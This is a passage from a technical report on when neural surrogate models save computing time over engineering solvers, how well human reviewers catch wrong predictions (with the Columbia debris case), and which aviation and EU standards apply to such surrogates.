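With 10,000 brackets, 500 training runs and 5% deferred, this comes to 500 + 500 = 1,000 runs, a tenth of what the solver alone would need. With 600 brackets, 500 training runs and 20% deferred, it comes to 500 + 120 = 620, which is 20 more than without a surrogate. The surrogate reduces the work only if

*N* > *M* / (1 − *d*)

which in the second case means more than 625 brackets. The deferral fraction also limits the gain in a very large search. At 5% the work can never fall more than twentyfold, and at 20% never more than fivefold.

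This count can overstate the surrogate's savings, because nobody would run a solver on 10,000 brackets. Without a surrogate, the engineer would let an optimiser call the solver directly, and it might find a good bracket in 300 runs. The surrogate's 1,000 solver runs would then take longer than the direct search. In Yeh's power-module study, training and the first finalists required 73 solver runs, about nine days of computing. That figure should be compared with the number of runs a direct search would have needed, rather than with the 20,000 designs each search evaluated.

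*Physics Enhanced Deep Surrogates for the Phonon Boltzmann Transport Equation* (2025) compares two ways of designing materials with a chosen heat conductivity: searching with the solver directly, and searching with a surrogate. The surrogate's total computing time includes generating its training data and training it. The two totals are equal after about four designs, so a firm that needs only one would do better with the solver.

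Other surrogates must be used far more before they save time. *Data-Driven Surrogate Modeling Techniques to Predict the Effective Contact Area* (2025) used a database of 15,878 simulations of rough surfaces pressed together. Everything else, including training and tuning, took only as much computing time as 14 more simulations. Such a surrogate saves time overall in studies that need tens of thousands of runs, such as calculating how uncertain inputs affect a result. A firm that already has the simulations can leave the time spent on them out of the calculation.

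### When training costs more than the data

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations*, include the time spent on training and on running the network. Their break-even number of predictions is

*N*\* = (*γM* + *τ*) / (1 − 1/*v*)

Here *γ* is the time needed to run one training simulation and *τ* the time needed to train the network, both measured in runs of the solver that the surrogate replaces. The network runs *v* times faster than that solver. If the engineer defers a fraction *d* of the cases to the solver, each prediction saves less time on average, and the denominator becomes 1 − *d* − 1/*v*.

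Training time hardly affects the break-even number for the bracket. If a solver run takes two hours and training takes 20 hours, *τ* is 10. With 500 training runs, 5% of cases deferred to the solver and a network that answers in a second, the break-even number is about 537, compared with 526 if training took no time.

Keeping the solver can save time when it is already fast, unless a great many predictions are needed. Huang and colleagues tested a Fourier neural operator on flow through porous material, where a solver run on the coarsest grid took 9 milliseconds. Training made up about 97% of the initial computing time on that grid, and no network with an error below 1% saved time overall before about 31,000 predictions. On the finest grid, a network trained on 1,000 solutions needed about 900,000 predictions. The network ran more slowly on that grid, and its accuracy depended mainly on the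 amount of training data, so a quick solver run on a coarse grid could still match it. The comparison favoured the network, which ran on a GPU (a graphics processor, well suited to neural networks) while the solver ran on one ordinary processor core.

A large speed ratio for single predictions is a poor guide to how much time a project will save. In one application from the original paper on Fourier neural operators, the network was 440 times faster than the solver per prediction. But generating the data and training the network took about 12 hours. The 30,000 predictions added little to that, and the solver took just over 18 hours for the same work, so the network was only about 1.5 times faster overall.

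### A surrogate inside a running simulation

Some surrogates replace only one part of a solver. A sheet-forming simulation, for example, calculates at thousands of points and at every time step how the metal responds to being stretched. A network could take over this calculation, with a gate that returns doubtful points to the exact routine. Four quantities determine whether that saves time:

- *f* is the share of the original run time that the replaced calculation takes.
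- *d* is the deferral fraction, here the share of calls that the gate sends to the exact routine.
- *g* is the cost of running the gate once, relative to one exact call.
- *r* is the cost of running the network once, relative to one exact call.

Let the original run take one unit of time. The rest of the program still takes 1 − *f*. Every call pays for the gate, the deferred calls also pay for the exact routine, and the others pay for the network. The replaced part therefore takes *f* × [*g* + *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*], and the speed-up is

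*S* = 1 / (1 − *f* [1 − (*g* + *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*)])

The run breaks even when the gate, the deferred calls and the network together cost as much as the exact routine did, so *g* + *d* + (1 − *d*)*r* = 1. Solving for *d* gives the break-even deferral fraction:

*d* = (1 − *g* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

The share *f* affects how much time the firm gains or loses, but not whether it gains or loses. Even a perfect network that took no time and needed no gate could speed up the run by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *f*).

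If the gate and the network each cost 5% of an exact call, the break-even deferral fraction is about 95%, and the speed-ups are:

| Replaced share of run time | Upper limit | 10% deferred | 50% deferred | 97% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 1.2 | 1.16 | 1.08 | 0.996 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 1.93 | 1.34 | 0.987 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.63 | 1.62 | 0.981 |

### The collapsing-star experiment

Thümmler and Kuroda measured all four quantities for the collapsing star in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*. Their network replaced the routine that computes how neutrinos and matter exchange energy, which the program calls for every grid cell at every step. This routine took longer per call than any other physics routine, and they had planned on a speed-up limit of about 2.7 because they mistook time per call for share of run time. When they timed the whole program, the routine took only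 16.9% of the time on the processor that determined the total run time, so no surrogate for it could make the run more than about 1.2 times faster.

One network took 17% as long per call as the exact routine, but the full run took as long as one using the solver. According to the formula, it should have been about 16% faster. The program divides the star among several processors, and each step lasts until the slowest one finishes, so when that processor speeds up, the step waits for another. The formula therefore overestimates the time saved in programs of this kind.

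The networks also went wrong when they ran without a gate, so Thümmler and Kuroda added one based on the Mahalanobis distance. It deferred about 97% of cells. These deferrals were correct because the network's errors had carried the simulation into states typically 73 times further from the training data than the training cases were from one another. But calculating the distance took 39% as long as an exact call, which put the break-even deferral fraction at 53%. By the formula, these measurements mean that the replaced part takes 136% of its former time and the whole simulation runs at 0.94 to 0.96 of its original speed, depending on the phase of the collapse.

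A faster gate would barely have changed the result, because even one that took no time would have given a speed-up of only about 1.003. Better compiler settings cut the gate's time to 15% of an exact call's, and a simplified distance cut it to 1.6%, which raised the break-even fraction to 82% and 98% respectively. A better network did not help much either. One network kept the simulation running four times as long as another, but the gate still deferred 98.1% of cells with it, compared with 99.7% with the worse network.

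On a detection scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the gate scored 0.996 for the large errors that crash a simulation but only 0.66 for the small ones that build up. The run whose density ended 19.9% too low had used the exact routine for 99.88% of the cells, so it made almost every solver call and still did not match the solver's accuracy.

Test error was also a poor guide to choosing a network. Across fourteen networks, those with larger test errors tended to keep the simulation running longer (rank correlation 0.73). The networks belonged to two families. Those trained on cells from the whole star had smaller errors on the common test set, but their simulations crashed sooner than those using networks trained on a narrow set of dense cells. After Thümmler and Kuroda controlled for family, the correlation was −0.04, though fourteen networks are too few to rule out a moderate link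 within a family. Choosing the network with the lowest test error would have meant choosing from the family whose simulations crashed sooner.

### What carries over to manufacturing

These percentages come from one program, one star and one arrangement of ordinary processors. A surrogate may save more time in other programs. Thümmler and Kuroda mention a different stellar simulation in which nuclear reactions took 59.5% of the run time, which would allow a speed-up of up to about 2.5 times. The limit for a forming simulation could be higher or lower.

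The formula applies to any program with replaceable parts, and a firm can measure its inputs before investing much in a surrogate. Thümmler and Kuroda recommend timing the whole program first and stopping there if the upper limit is too low. The firm should then time the network and the gate inside the real program. When timed on its own, their gate seemed to take 3% as long as an exact call, less than a tenth of the true figure. A short trial run can estimate the deferral fraction.

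The drift may carry over as well, because each step in a forming simulation starts from the stresses at the end of the previous one. In a search among separate brackets, a wrong stress for one bracket affects the next bracket's dimensions only if an optimiser uses it to decide where to look. Deferral fractions near 97% are therefore less likely in a design search, although a search that moves to the edge of the training range, as Yeh's did, will raise the fraction.

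### How well published speed-ups hold up

Both calculations take the solver's speed as given, so a slow solver makes a surrogate's time savings look larger. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews research on fluid flow and related equations. Of the 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard numerical method, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. Some timed a rough network against a much more accurate solver run, although the solver could also have run faster at lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient solver. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, the solver beat the network in seven.

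That survey covers older work and no solid mechanics. Yang and Wang (2026), in *How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization*, made a later check in a field closer to the bracket. Topology optimisation decides where to put material in a part, for example to make it as stiff as possible for its weight. They ran the published code of eight methods on one workstation. For Optimize Any Topology, a network that generates designs, the advantage shrank as the comparison became fairer:

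| Comparison, on a grid of 256 by 256 elements | How much faster the network was |
|---|---|
| Published times | 134 times |
| Both published programs on the same workstation | 78.6 times |
| An efficient program for the same classical method | 18.6 times |
| The efficient program, timed only until its design was as good as the network's | 3.5 times |

Yang and Wang identified the stopping point for the last row after the runs, which gives the classical method its best case. Other versions of this comparison gave advantages of 1.5 to 3.5 times. The second method they studied in depth was slower than the efficient classical program on all six test problems. Of the remaining six, two kept their advantage, one kept a much smaller advantage, one lost it, and two could not be compared fairly. Some speed claims evidently hold up under a careful check, but the published figure gives little indication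 of which ones will.

*Optimize Any Topology* (2025) puts the network's break-even point at about 2.32 million uses, mostly because of the cost of generating training data. Its developers argue that the network is still worthwhile because it brings fast design to people without large computers. If the network takes half a second per design and is 3.5 times faster, each use saves just over a second, and a rough calculation puts the break-even point above ten million uses.

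The efficient classical program was about four times as fast as the one published with the network, and the other in-depth comparison found a speedup of up to twentyfold. A firm can get this speedup without a surrogate's errors. Thümmler and Kuroda likewise point to a redesigned exact solver for their neutrino calculation, whose developers reported speeds on a GPU up to 100 times those of a single processor core.

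Networks can still be faster than solvers in a fair comparison. Huang and Stuart (2026), in *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs*, compared only the time per prediction, excluding data and training. In all three tests, networks were faster at low to moderate accuracy and solvers were the better choice at high accuracy. On flow through porous material, the network's error levelled off near 0.5% even with more data or a larger network. On vehicles, the network had the advantage of predicting only surface pressure, whereas the solver had to compute the airflow all around the car.

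The faster a surrogate is relative to its solver, the more cases can go back to the solver while still saving time. In *Neural network scaling and generalization for 3D strain fields in heterogeneous materials* (2026), a network took 0.16 seconds per prediction and a solver took 1.39 seconds on the same type of GPU, a ratio of 8.7. If a gate sent 20% of those cases back to the solver, the overall speedup would fall to about 3.2, before counting training time. With a thousandfold ratio, the same gate would leave a speedup of almost 5.

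### When oversight is cheap and when it defeats the purpose

Checking the surrogate's predictions with the solver adds the least time at the end of a large design search. The firm will build only one bracket, so it needs reliable results for only a few finalists, however many candidates the surrogate has ranked. Checking ten finalists adds 2% to the time spent on 500 training runs. Even if a false accept would be so expensive that the firm wants to check every bracket it might build, it has only those ten to check.

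A surrogate can also save time when the solver checks every step of a search. In *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026), the optimiser ran a true evaluation of every step the network proposed. The network still saved time once a single evaluation took longer than about 12 to 17 milliseconds, because the optimiser no longer needed extra evaluations to work out which way to move. A stress analysis that takes hours is far above this threshold.

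If the solver has to finish every case, a surrogate can still supply the starting point, but this saves only a modest amount of time. *MD-PNOP* (2025) reports about 50% less computing time for neutron transport, with the solver's accuracy unchanged. *Latent Inversion of Material Coefficients from Boundary Data via Finite Tests* (2026) reconstructs a material's properties from measurements at its edge. Even with a starting point from the surrogate, the finite-element refinement took most of the run time.

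Oversight takes a lot of solver time when the firm acts on every prediction. A supplier that makes a different bracket for each of 10,000 customers cannot limit its checks to ten finalists. If the stakes or the surrogate's errors force it to send 80% of the brackets to the solver, the surrogate can cut solver work by at most 20%, and 500 training runs reduce that saving to 15%. A surrogate also saves little time if the firm needs only slightly more than *M* predictions, if a well-written solver is nearly as fast, or if the surrogate replaces a part of the simulation that takes little of the run time.

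A surrogate can shorten the engineers' wait even when it adds to the total computing time. In the search with 600 brackets, the surrogate raises the total from 600 solver runs to 620, but the firm can do the 500 training runs in parallel before the design work starts. The engineers then wait for 120 runs instead of 600, and get the other 480 results almost immediately from the surrogate. A firm with idle computers and a tight deadline might accept the extra 20 runs to shorten the wait.

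## Can engineers catch a wrong prediction?

Most firms have an engineer review a result before anyone acts on it. When the result comes from a surrogate, that review may be the only chance to catch a wrong prediction before it reaches the factory.

### What a reviewer can do

An engineer reviewing a bracket usually starts with the stress plot. The stress should peak at the inner corner and around the holes, and be low in parts that carry no load. If the designer has added a hole and the plot shows no rise in stress at its edge, something is wrong. But a plot that is 5% too low everywhere looks just like a correct one.

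A hand calculation tests the level of the stress as well as the pattern. Suppose the heaviest load, 12 kilonewtons, acts 60 mm from the bolted face on a wall 6 mm thick and 80 mm deep. Treating the bracket as a simple beam gives

stress = 6 × 12,000 × 60 / (6 × 80²) ≈ 113 MPa

The inner corner raises this by a factor of perhaps 1.8 to 2.2, so the peak should be between about 200 and 250 MPa. A prediction of 120 MPa would stand out, whether the surrogate had missed the corner or someone had typed in half the load. An error of 20 MPa would not stand out, even though it is twice the standard deviation of the surrogate's errors. The reviewer also has to take the load from the original specification, because a calculation that uses the surrogate's inputs would repeat any mistakes in them.

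Engineers can compare a prediction with results for similar parts, which helps when a design looks too good. In Yeh's power-module study, a predicted ceramic stress lower than that of any design in the database was reason enough to run the solver.

| Step | Errors it could reveal | Errors it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the predicted field | A missing stress peak, impossible values | The right pattern at the wrong level |
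| Hand calculation from the original drawing and load | Wrong units, wrong load, very large errors | Errors of 10% or so |
| Comparison with similar parts | A search winner that looks too good | Errors that the older results share |
| Solver run | The surrogate's own error | Solver bias, wrong load or material data |
| Physical test | Errors in the surrogate, the solver and their inputs | Problems with shapes or loads outside the test |

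A reviewer can also refuse to sign. Refusing reveals no error, but it makes someone run the solver or test the part.

### Why people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems that the machine fails to flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

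Checking also becomes less rewarding as the surrogate improves. If a surrogate is wrong about one bracket in 250, a reviewer who carefully checks 50 predictions has an 82% chance of finding nothing wrong. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and one described the result: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

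### What experiments have found

A search found no experiments in which engineers reviewed surrogate predictions. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) reports one of the closest studies, a trial of an AI gear-design tool. An experienced gear designer simply took the AI's top suggestion. When the model rated all the options equally, he became indecisive and frustrated and did not fall back on his own intuition. One person's behaviour cannot show how common such reliance is.

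Dissanayake and colleagues also ran a controlled study in which 36 people did Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, visibly failed its checks, or contained a silent defect that passed them. A surrogate's errors are nearly always silent in this sense. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while remaining confident in their judgement. Many ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread evidence of it.

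Engineering students did better in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026). Each of the 38 students saw four answers by GPT-5.1 to basic physics questions, two right and two wrong, each with a short explanation. The students accepted a wrong answer in 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) and rejected a right one in 16 of 76 (21.1%). More frequent AI users tended to judge fewer answers correctly (rank correlation −0.36). This doesn't show that using AI weakened their judgement, because students who find physics hard may also use AI more.

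At the students' error rates, reviewing the bracket predictions would be worthwhile but tiresome. If 4 of 1,000 predictions were wrong, a reviewer would reject nearly all 4, along with about 210 sound ones. Running the solver on every rejected bracket would cost about 43,000 euros, not counting the reviewer's time, and would prevent failed prototypes worth about 184,000 euros. But with nearly 60 false alarms for every error caught, the reviewer might well stop rejecting predictions.

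The students could also work out the answers themselves. Wrong advice does more harm when the task is hard to do unaided. In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), misleading AI advice cut accuracy from 51% to 44% in a professional dermatology task, and from 51% to 34% among non-experts judging art. In the art task, people who coped better with wrong advice tended to do worse when the advice was right, so some of them probably distrusted the AI's advice in general.

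*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots on choosing a diversion airport. In one scenario, the AI favoured Hanover, and pilots erred if they chose it without considering the traffic there. One of eight pilots made this mistake without AI, compared with six, four and three of eight using three versions of the AI. With groups this small, only the difference between one and six is hard to attribute to chance.

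Explaining the AI's advice does not necessarily help people tell good advice from bad. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measured how often people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. The rate rose from 61.8% with plain advice to 66.9% with explanations and a breakdown of the advice, but this was because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at spotting its mistakes. The AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who always followed it would have scored 75%.

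Experts doing their own job seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on realistic tasks. Studies that did find the bias in experts on such tasks found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies relied on paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists showed clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases. They were more inclined to reject advice that contradicted their first assessment, even when the advice was right.

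But a pathologist can look at the same tissue as the AI, and inspectors in the factory experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) could check the product itself for wrong components. An engineer can't see stress in a drawing. With only a surrogate's plot, the engineer has less independent evidence than any of these experts, so the favourable results for experts may not carry over.

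### The Columbia debris analysis

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia launched, a block of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers on the ground had two weeks to work out whether the damage was dangerous. On 1 February, the shuttle broke up on re-entry and all seven astronauts died.

To estimate the damage, the engineers used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives the full equation. Leaving out the material properties, it is

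depth ∝ *d* × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × (*V* − *V*\*)^(2/3)

where *d* is the debris's diameter, *L* its length, *V* its speed at right angles to the surface and *V*\* the speed needed to break the tile's coating. For debris of a given shape, doubling the diameter doubles the predicted depth. Crater was a fitted model, like a surrogate, and its calibration tests had used pieces of at most 3 cubic inches. The Board estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times as large. Yet three of the four inputs with stated limits (density, speed and *L*/*d*) were within range. Only the diameter, 6 inches against a maximum of 2, was outside.

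Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, which would have exposed the aluminium beneath to the heat of re-entry. The analysts discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth in tests with small pieces, and because it did not account for the tile's stronger lower layer. However, the small-piece tests did not show how Crater would behave with a piece hundreds of times larger.

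The front edge of the wing was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon. A similar formula, calibrated with ice, indicated that debris would penetrate it at angles above 15 degrees. In the only scenario where the foam hit this edge, the angle was 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the analysts judged that it would not penetrate the edge. Some engineers were uncomfortable with this, but nobody did another analysis of the edge. The Board later found that the foam had critically damaged the edge.

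The analysts found reasons to dismiss two alarming predictions, so they did not accept the machine's answers too readily. Outside a model's tested range, a reviewer has little basis for correcting its answer in either direction and needs new evidence.

The engineers knew this and asked for military images of the wing. Spaceflight Now's *Initial Foam Strike Identification*, a copy of the Board's account, describes how managers cancelled the request. The chair of the mission management team asked several colleagues whether there was a "requirement" for images, but did not ask the engineers analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it. The engineers then believed they had to prove a "mandatory need" for images, which was hard to do without the images.

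The uncertainty faded at each step on the way to the managers:

- On 24 January the analysts gave a 40-minute briefing and stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit, and that Crater was far outside its data. One slide had a title saying that the test data indicated "conservatism". The size of the foam compared with the test pieces was on the bottom line.
- An hour later, a manager summarised the briefing for the mission management team in about three minutes, without the slides. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but said the analysis showed no danger of burn-through.
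- The chair repeated the conclusion without the uncertainty.
- The official minutes did not mention the debris strike.

The Board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded separately from the shuttle programme, with no responsibility for its schedule or costs and with sole power to waive technical standards. It also criticised NASA because managers made engineers prove that the shuttle was in danger instead of asking for proof that it was safe.

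### What EASA's levels ask of people

The European aviation regulator, EASA, classifies AI by how it shares work with people. Its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* covers two levels and leaves a third, "advanced automation", for later. The guidance is not binding, but it shows applicants what EASA is likely to expect.

At Level 1, "assistance to human", the AI supplies information or advice, and the person has to judge it before acting. A surrogate that gives an engineer a stress prediction fits Level 1. At Level 2, "human-AI teaming", the person and the system share authority over the operation, so the person must also follow what the system is doing and be ready to step in. A surrogate that adjusts a moulding machine under an operator's supervision would be closer to Level 2.

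The guidance has sections on explaining outputs to users, teaming, interface design, and managing errors and failures. But classifying a surrogate as Level 1 does not make the engineer's judgement reliable. If the engineer accepts 10,000 predictions without checking them, the surrogate is making the decisions, whatever its official level.

### Who answers for the signature

Engineers have long signed off results they could not reproduce by hand, such as the stress at 100,000 nodes. A colleague can check a solver's result by building a second model from the same drawing, refining the mesh or using another program, but running the surrogate again gives the same number and so can't reveal an error.

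According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), someone can be held responsible for a system's behaviour only if that behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. An engineer who receives only a coloured plot meets neither requirement. To understand the prediction well enough, the engineer would need to know the surrogate's domain of validity, its errors on similar brackets and where its inputs came from. To influence the outcome, they must be able to order a solver run or stop the release.

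It seems fairer to divide responsibility than to make whoever signs answer for everything. The person who declared the domain of validity answers for the evidence behind it, and the engineer who signs answers for the inputs, for staying within that domain and for the checks on this bracket. Full responsibility would give the signer a strong reason to check, but if the signer lacks the means to do so, the firm has named someone to blame without making the part any safer. Legal liability may fall differently, depending on the country and the contract, as in the San Onofre case.

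### Does skill with solvers fade?

Few engineers would run a solver often if surrogates handled most predictions. If a team of five uses the solver only to check ten finalists a year, each engineer runs it about twice a year. They would still have to recognise a bad mesh or a wrong boundary condition when a gate sends them a difficult case.

The search found no study of whether solver skills fade in this way, only hints that they might. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI". Before Columbia's last flight, Boeing had moved the Crater work from California to Houston, and few experienced engineers were willing to relocate. The Houston engineer who ran Crater during the mission had used it only twice before. He had reservations about using it for such a large piece of foam, but did not consult the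 more experienced engineers in California.

Teaching may prevent some of the loss. *Blinded by the Byte*, an opinion piece by Hanson, a professor of structural engineering, describes interviews with 35 practising engineers about 71 errors. Nearly a fifth of the errors were found only in the field. Engineers had found two-fifths of the errors using skills they had been taught. Hanson then taught such skills to undergraduates for 14 years. In his tests, students on the advanced course became better than practising engineers at explaining why a result was reasonable, but were still not as good at picking the most reasonable one. Rape (2026) is trying a similar approach in *Critical Evaluation of AI-Generated Solutions as an Assessment Strategy in Engineering Mechanics*, asking students to look for errors in AI solutions. Neither paper shows how long the skill lasts without practice. A firm could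 keep some solver work as practice, for example by rotating the checks on finalists among its engineers.

### When review is a real barrier

The evidence that human review catches wrong predictions is mixed. The students rejected 92% of wrong answers and the pathologists seldom gave in to bad advice, but the confident programmers missed silent defects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that approving every decision turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. In a January 2026 survey reported by R&D World, 88.8% of the engineers and engineering students who used AI said they trusted its results only with verification. This does not show that their checks catch errors, since the programmers who missed defects were also sure of their judgement.

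Engineers can catch wrong predictions under some conditions but not others. They need information that does not come from the surrogate, such as a hand calculation, a solver run or a strain gauge reading. Writing down an expected range before looking at the prediction also helps. The surrogate's own error estimate is no substitute, since it is least reliable for unfamiliar designs.

The reviewer also needs time. Reviewing ten finalists at 15 minutes each takes two and a half hours, but reviewing 10,000 brackets for a supplier with 10,000 customers would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Such a supplier would do better to have engineers review a sample thoroughly and use a gate for the rest.

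Engineers need the authority to investigate a doubtful prediction as much as they need the time. Columbia's engineers had doubts and knew what evidence they needed, but could not obtain it. A bracket reviewer who suspects an error should be able to order a 200-euro solver run without first proving that the bracket is unsafe.

Finally, the firm needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. A manufacturer could add brackets whose predictions contain known errors to the normal workload and withdraw them before production. If a reviewer catches all of 20 such errors, the firm can be 95% confident that the catch rate for errors of this kind is at least 86%. To show a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence, the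 reviewer would have to catch all of 59. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a smooth stress field with the corner stress 15% too low. The firm should also count how many sound brackets the reviewer rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

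## What standards and regulators ask for, and what an assurance file contains

A firm that knows how well its surrogate and its reviewers perform may still have to prove it to a customer or a regulator. Two sets of rules are relevant, and they are easy to confuse. One covers simulation used as evidence, that is, any calculation that helps show a product is safe, such as a stress analysis of the bracket. The other covers AI inside products and operations, such as a network that adjusts the pump while it runs. A surrogate in a design office is AI, but its output is evidence, so it falls mainly under the simulation rules, even though most of them were written for solvers.

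### Rules for simulation used as evidence

The document closest to the bracket's stress analysis is EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a proposed certification memorandum numbered CM-S-014. It advises makers of large aeroplanes on using simulation to show that a structure meets the rules. Its topics include verification, validation, uncertainty, extrapolation beyond tested cases, staff expertise and record keeping. The memorandum applies only to finite element, finite difference and finite volume methods, so it does not cover neural networks. EASA thinks many of its points hold for other disciplines, however.

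The memorandum would not be binding even if EASA finished it. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, revised on 17 December 2025, lists it as still under review following public comments, more than five years after the proposal.

NASA's standard for models and simulations is finished, and the current version dates from March 2024. NASA uses it for its own programmes, and firms can adopt it too. *Certification by Analysis* (Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov, 2025) explains that assessors rate a model from 0 to 4 on several factors and compare each rating with a target. Some factors concern the model's development, such as the quality of its data, its verification and its validation. Others concern a particular use, such as how closely it resembles past uses and how well the engineers know the uncertainty in the inputs. This separation suits surrogates,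 because a bracket surrogate with an excellent test record would rate well on development but badly on use if someone applied it to 3 mm walls.

ASME's standards are voluntary unless a contract or regulator requires them. V&V 10 covers solid mechanics, V&V 20 covers fluid flow and heat transfer, and V&V 40 covers medical devices. All three are written for physics-based models, so a firm has to adapt them for a surrogate.

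Regulators accept approximate models. For flutter, a vibration that draws energy from the airflow and can destroy a wing, a full flow simulation takes too much computing. Garcia (2026), in *Aeroelastic certification with EASA*, identifies the doublet-lattice method as the certification standard. This is a much simpler calculation that engineers correct with validated data. Manufacturers then support the analysis with vibration, wind tunnel or flight tests. Advocates of qualified surrogates can cite this as a precedent, although the doublet-lattice method solves stated equations and has been used for decades, whereas each surrogate is new.

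### Rules for AI inside products and operations

EASA's guidance on machine learning, whose second issue came out in March 2024, is for applicants who build machine learning into safety-related systems. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) reports that EASA published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA wrote the proposal's detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to add the framework to the rules for each branch of aviation.

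The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a more technical standard, ARP6983/ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that month, still listed the standard as under development.

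The first edition will leave out the most critical systems. Aviation engineers give each component a development assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the first edition covers only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. EASA will also initially refuse machine learning at levels A and B.

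Their paper describes a neural network that Collins Aerospace built to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots, replacing a slower algorithm that needs much more computing. Collins chose a level D function, where the pilot makes the decision. It gave the US regulator, the FAA, a description of the network and its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The network had to meet the same assurance requirements as conventional software at that level.

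It is less clear how EASA will treat a surrogate used only in design. Garcia, an EASA structures expert, lists surrogate models among future developments in flutter certification and refers manufacturers to EASA's AI guidance and NPA 2025-07. But Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows work on AI-based tools as separate from the NPA 2025-07 rulemaking. A manufacturer that wants to submit surrogate predictions should ask EASA early which rules will apply.

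Outside aviation, the EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. AI in a regulated product is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the product itself, and product law also requires an outside body to assess that product. A design-office surrogate is not a component of the pump, so it will normally fall outside this category, even if a wrong prediction could cause serious harm. A network that controls the pump's emergency shutdown might be high-risk. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

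The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires outside assessment of safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. A surrogate that predicts stress in a bracket is not such a component, but the manufacturer would still have to answer for any stress value it supplied, because a machine's technical documentation must include the design calculations.

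In 2023, DNV, which certifies ships and energy equipment, published DNV-RP-0671, a voluntary recommended practice for AI-enabled systems. It organises assurance as claims with supporting evidence, and a firm could use the same method for a design tool.

| Document | Latest known status | Does it cover a design-office surrogate? |
|---|---|---|
| EASA CM-S-014 | Proposed in 2020, unfinished in December 2025 | No, but most of its principles carry over |
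| NASA's standard for models and simulations | Current version from March 2024 | Its rating factors are usable |
| ASME V&V 10, 20 and 40 | Published, voluntary | Only by adaptation |
| EASA's machine learning guidance | Issue 2, March 2024, not binding | Unclear |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed in November 2025 | Unclear |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Still under development in June 2026 | No, it is for aeronautical products |
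| DNV-RP-0671 | Published in 2023, voluntary | Its method is usable |
| EU AI Act | In force, high-risk duties postponed | Normally not as high-risk |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from January 2027 | Only through the design calculations |

### Evidence in proportion to risk

A firm with no binding rule for its surrogate still has to decide how much evidence is enough. ASME's V&V 40, published in 2018, offers a way to do so. The engineer first writes down the question that the model helps to answer and exactly how the model contributes. Two judgements then determine the model risk:

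- *Influence* is how much the decision rests on the model, compared with other evidence.
- *Consequence* is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

Higher risk requires more thorough verification and validation. The standard prescribes no formula, and firms usually combine grades such as low, medium and high in a table.

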